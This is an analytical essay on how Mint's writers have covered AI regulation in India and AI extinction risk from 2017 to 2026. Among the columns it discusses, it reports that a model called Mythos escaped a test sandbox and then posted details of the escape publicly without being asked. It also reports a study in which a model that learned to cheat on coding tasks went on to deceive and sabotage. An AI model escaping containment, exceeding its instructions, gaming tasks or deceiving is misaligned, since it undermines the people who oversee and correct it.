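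In June Vaishnaw said that India needed a new law because the world of AI was very different from the world of 2000, when Parliament passed the Information Technology Act, according to exchange4media's *AI era may need a new rulebook*. On 9 July Krishnan, MeitY's top civil servant, said that the ministry would begin drafting AI regulation. In December the government had still preferred to rely on existing laws where possible, as IAPP noted in a later *Notes from the Asia-Pacific region* (2026).

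Mint had expected the results of the Guidelines to settle whether India needed a law. The reason Vaishnaw gave in June for the change was the age of the Information Technology Act, but the Act was nearly as old when his ministry published the Guidelines. The change does little to undermine Mint's editorial, which had left the question open. Matthan has more to reconsider, because he had agreed that India needed no specific AI law.

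On 8 October Vaishnaw promised a consultation paper within a month as the basis for India's AI rules, according to Hindustan Times' *India to release AI regulation consultation paper within a month* (2026). He said safety was now "the most important point" and dwelt on deepfakes, according to *Govt coming out with paper on AI regulations next month* (2026), from the news agency IANS. He kept some of the Guidelines' approach, still wanting a "techno-legal solution" and expecting companies to take the main responsibility for dealing with the risks.

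The one-month period ended in early November without a paper. On 6 December, Hindustan Times reported that MeitY had attributed the delay to developments in advanced AI models, and placed it in the context of global concerns about AI and encryption.

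## What Mint's writers say about the risks of AI

It is unclear whether Mint has an editorial position on existential risk, the possibility that AI causes human extinction or an irreversible loss of human control. The unsigned opinion pieces that are partly free to read cover regulation, data centres' electricity use, and the danger of one chatbot dominating India. Searches for a Mint editorial on existential risk found none, but they also returned no pages from Livemint itself, so Mint may well have published one. Signed articles on the subject are easier to find, and their writers disagree with one another.

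### Guest writers from 2017 to 2025

In August 2017 Livemint published *Should We Fear Artificial Intelligence?* by R. Shashank Reddy, then a research analyst at Carnegie India (Reddy, 2017). Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg had just quarrelled online about "doomsday scenarios", and Reddy mostly took Zuckerberg's side. He called existing systems "pretty dumb". AlphaGo, the program that had beaten the world's best Go players, could not pick out a cat from a set of animal pictures unless programmers rebuilt it and made it forget Go. Musk was worried about artificial general intelligence, a system that can do many tasks as well as a person, but Reddy thought that was possibly decades away, if it came at all.

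Reddy worried more about jobs, weapons and privacy. Economists disagreed about whether automation would destroy more jobs than it created, and he thought this uncertainty was a reason for concern. He thought the danger of an autonomous weapon was that it "would not be smart enough" to judge whether an attack was proportionate. He also warned that companies could piece together detailed profiles of their users, and that governments could use this data for surveillance and predictive policing.

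Reddy's case against fearing extinction was about timing, and it has held up poorly. A chatbot can now recognise a cat, explain a Go opening and write a program without anyone rebuilding it for each task, though Reddy limited his claim to the near future. His other point, that talk of a theoretical risk must not distract policymakers from present harms, doesn't depend on timing. But he assumes that the two compete for attention, and his own article includes a counterexample, since the United Nations was preparing formal talks on autonomous weapons in the same year that Musk was issuing his warnings.

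Exactly six years later, on 7 August 2023, Mint printed nearly the opposite view. V. Anantha Nageswaran, the Indian government's chief economic adviser, and his co-author Aparajita Tripathi had written in May that people would probably outlive the predicted doomsday, but the film *Oppenheimer* made them think again. In *Artificial vs human intelligence*, Nageswaran and Tripathi (2023) borrowed the argument from risk management that the expected loss from a disaster is its probability multiplied by its size. If AI has a one-in-a-thousand chance of killing all eight billion people, the expected loss is eight million lives. They concluded that extinction deserves serious weight even if optimists are right that it is unlikely.

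This argument is a good reply to anyone who dismisses the risk only because it is small. Ravindran drew the opposite conclusion from a tiny chance of extinction when he defended the New Delhi summit. However, the expected loss depends heavily on the probability, and the part of the article that is free to read gives no estimate of it. At one in a billion, the expected loss falls to eight lives. The argument also doesn't establish what a government should do. Nageswaran's job makes the article more interesting, but the article doesn't commit Mint or the government to his view.

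"Colleagues or overlords? The debate over AI bots rages on", by Catherine Thorbecke, appeared in Mint on 24 June 2025. Thorbecke is a Bloomberg Opinion columnist, so Mint probably reprinted the article from there, though Magzter names no original publisher. Thorbecke (2025) contrasted the fear that robots will kill everyone with the hope that they will become valued colleagues. She reported a Japanese researcher's argument that AI safety depends on working towards the second outcome.

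The summary under the headline includes a complaint about "too much fear-mongering", but Thorbecke's opening paragraphs are less one-sided. She recalled that in 2023 Musk and others had called for a six-month pause in developing advanced systems, and that hundreds of AI leaders had then ranked extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Since then, she wrote, "accelerationists", who want faster progress, had largely drowned out the "doomers", and companies and countries had dismissed the early calls for safety. If she is right, the people warning about AI had already lost most of their influence, and it is hard to see how there could be too much fear.

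### Matthan on predicting and steering

Matthan is more worried about AI than his praise for the Guidelines might suggest. In *Letter from 2035*, an April 2025 column written as a letter from the future, Matthan (2025) imagined how AI agents, programs that carry out tasks for a user, might come to run people's lives. The agents begin by scheduling meetings, writing emails and sometimes dealing with customer care. They do this so well that people hand them more and more, until by 2035 the agents are "virtual proxies" and people's main way of dealing with the world. In the column's opening, people give up power for convenience, without any machine seizing it.

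The summary in Mint says that the legal and social role of agents should be clear before this happens. In the version on his own site, *Possible Futures*, Matthan was fairly hopeful that people could limit the harm if they stayed clear-eyed about the consequences of their actions today. His own story gives a reason to doubt this, because letting an agent answer one more kind of email is a very small choice, and people may never face the large one.

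Matthan (2025) was calmer on 1 October in *Human curiosity will see us through the AI revolution*, where he wrote that people usually overestimate the disruption from a new technology in the short term and underestimate it in the long term. Mechanical looms wiped out much of the handloom trade but made clothes cheaper. Sewing machines ended most hand-stitched tailoring but gave rise to ready-to-wear clothing, and electric street lights put lamplighters out of work but made the evenings longer for everyone else. He then asked whether people should simply wait for the benefits of AI, or whether AI was different. The headline suggests he was optimistic, but the free part of the article ends before his answer.

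These examples are better evidence about society as a whole than about the people who lose out. Many of the Indian weavers who could not compete with British mills in the nineteenth century never benefited from the textile boom. And if people underestimate long-term disruption, they may be underestimating its harms as well as its benefits.

Five weeks later Matthan took up a much darker book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, an American group that has long warned about advanced AI. Yudkowsky and Soares divide intelligence into predicting the world and steering it. Predicting means guessing correctly what will happen, as people do when they expect the sun to rise in the east. Steering means finding and carrying out the actions that lead to a chosen outcome, as a driver does when following directions to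 a town. In *Humans risk becoming tools in the hands of AI systems*, Matthan (2025) attributed humanity's dominance over other species to its skill at both.

Matthan wrote that AI systems are very good at the first and struggle with the second. Large language models predict the next piece of text well enough to hold long conversations that are often indistinguishable from human ones. (Matthan wrote "letter", but the unit is usually a word or part of a word.) He called such intelligence, without the ability to act, "intelligence in a cage".

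The free text ends there, before Matthan gets to the people in his headline. One possible connection is that a system that can't act could still get things done by choosing a goal and telling people how to carry it out. Matthan may have argued it differently, but some work already looks like this. For example, a delivery rider whose app picks the orders, route and deadline is close to being the app's tool.

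The book is about a far more capable machine and argues that losing control is the default outcome of building superhuman AI, according to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025). In *If someone builds it, will everyone die?*, The Argument's reviewer accepted that "it would be game over" if an AI were smarter than any human who has ever lived, could form long-term goals and carry them out, and had no specific preference for people living happily.

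Matthan's headline and the book describe different dangers. A system that needs people as tools has a reason to keep them alive. The AI in the book would need nobody, which is why its authors expect extinction rather than servitude. Servitude could lead to extinction if people spent years acting on a system's behalf and it then learned to do without them. But someone who thinks the book is wrong about extinction can still share Matthan's worry, because it requires only a system that gives good advice and people who find it convenient to follow.

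The distinction also weakens his October column. Looms and street lights could neither predict nor steer, so their history is a poor guide to AI, which already predicts and may learn to steer. Mint also ran more optimistic opinion pieces. The day after his warning, it published *India could be AI's biggest bet*. According to its summary, the country's multitudes "could make excellent use of AI enablers".

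### Matthan on Mythos

Anthropic, an American AI company, announced that its model Claude Mythos was too dangerous to release because it had found thousands of unknown security flaws in widely used software. *Why Anthropic's Mythos AI raises sovereignty concerns* (Matthan, 2026), published on 15 April, lists some of them. One had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, and another for 16 years in FFmpeg, a video library that billions of devices use. The model had also combined flaws in Linux in a way that would let an attacker take complete control of a machine.

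Five months after describing AI as intelligence in a cage, Matthan wrote about Mythos, a model that had escaped from a sandbox, an isolated environment for running software. Testers had asked it to try to escape and to contact a researcher. It did both, then posted details of what it had done on public websites without being asked. This is steering in the sense Matthan had borrowed from the book.

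In the free part of the column, Matthan is more interested in who controls the repairs. Over 99% of the flaws had no fix yet, so Anthropic was keeping the details secret. He expected the fixes to come, but asked "who gets to decide when, and for whom". The question is a fair one for India, because its banks and government offices run on much of the same software, and an American company now knew about flaws in it that they did not. Anthropic did give the model to selected organisations so that they could secure their systems, but everyone else had to wait.

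Matthan took Anthropic's account largely at face value, at least in the opening. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, later reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026). It found a real jump in the model's ability to exploit flaws, but the practical gain in finding them was unclear. The escape and the Linux attack are therefore stronger grounds for concern than the count of thousands of flaws, though the question of who decides matters in either case.

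### Schools, jobs and badly taught models

Other writers in Mint have been alarmed about more immediate harms. Anurag Behar, who heads the Azim Premji Foundation, an Indian education charity, thinks AI is destroying people's capacity to think and that schools must shield children from it. In *AI in education*, Behar (2025) also expected AI to destroy jobs, make fakes indistinguishable from the truth and help rogue actors cause "uncontainable violence". He wrote that much of this had already begun. His remark about fakes is the closest that the free opening of any of these articles comes to discussing deepfakes.

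Behar wanted the caution "we reserve for drugs". A drug company has to show that its product is safe and effective before selling it, so, taken literally, the comparison would keep chatbots out of classrooms until somebody had run trials on how they affect learning. That is nearly the opposite of the approach in the Guidelines, which Mint praised eight days after printing Behar's column. In the column's opening, he asserts the damage to children's thinking without giving evidence, though he may give it later.

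Mint's reporting on jobs is more cautious than Behar's prediction, but it leaves AI's role hard to judge. In November 2025, *HP to cut jobs after profit outlook miss* reported that the company would cut 4,000 to 6,000 employees by fiscal 2028 by using more AI tools. A company with a disappointing forecast has an obvious reason to describe layoffs as modernisation. In April 2026, *AI, West Asia war hit campus hiring* described the "first cracks" in recruitment of that year's graduates. The headline names both AI and the war as causes, and the only sentence that is free to read doesn't separate their effects, so companies might have hired fewer graduates because of the war alone.

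In November 2025, Mint ran "When LLMs learn to take shortcuts, they become evil", which opens by comparing model training to parents accidentally teaching their children the wrong lesson. The headline fits a result Anthropic published that month. A model that learned to cheat on programming tasks also began to deceive and sabotage in other situations, although nobody had trained it to. This matters for the extinction debate because a model can acquire bad aims this way that its developers never chose. The free listing names no author, so the article could be Mint's own or a reprint.

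### The extinction warnings of September 2026

In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned and wrote a post accusing the leading AI companies of "gambling with our lives". The post drew over 110 million views, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), and millions of people learned that AI researchers routinely put the chance of catastrophe at 10%, 20% or more. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's alignment science team, personally estimated the chance at more than 10% within a decade, according to the Center for AI Safety's newsletter *AISN #81* (2026).

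Searches found no Mint article on these warnings or on that autumn's calls to slow AI development. A business daily is unlikely to have ignored them, and any articles are probably behind the paywall or on Livemint. The latest Mint items found on AI risk are Matthan's column and the report on hiring, both from April.

Other Indian papers did take up the debate. *Ahimsa against extinction* (2026), a column in the rival business daily Business Standard, takes its title from the principle of non-violence that Gandhi made famous. Its summary read "India cannot be a bystander to superintelligence", which is very different from Reddy's advice in 2017.

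*Preventing a Jurassic Park moment for AI* (2026), an opinion article in *Hindustan Times*, is closer to Reddy's. Its caption dismisses "some hypothetical superintelligence's decision to destroy humanity" and names corporate recklessness as the real danger. The proposed remedy is to hold AI companies liable for their products, as the law does in other industries. But risking extinction is itself reckless, and Coxon accused the companies of recklessness because he thought they might get everyone killed. Liability is a sensible remedy when a chatbot gives dangerous medical advice, since the patient can sue and the company can pay. It works much less well for a catastrophe that would cost more than any company owns, and not at all if nobody survives to sue.
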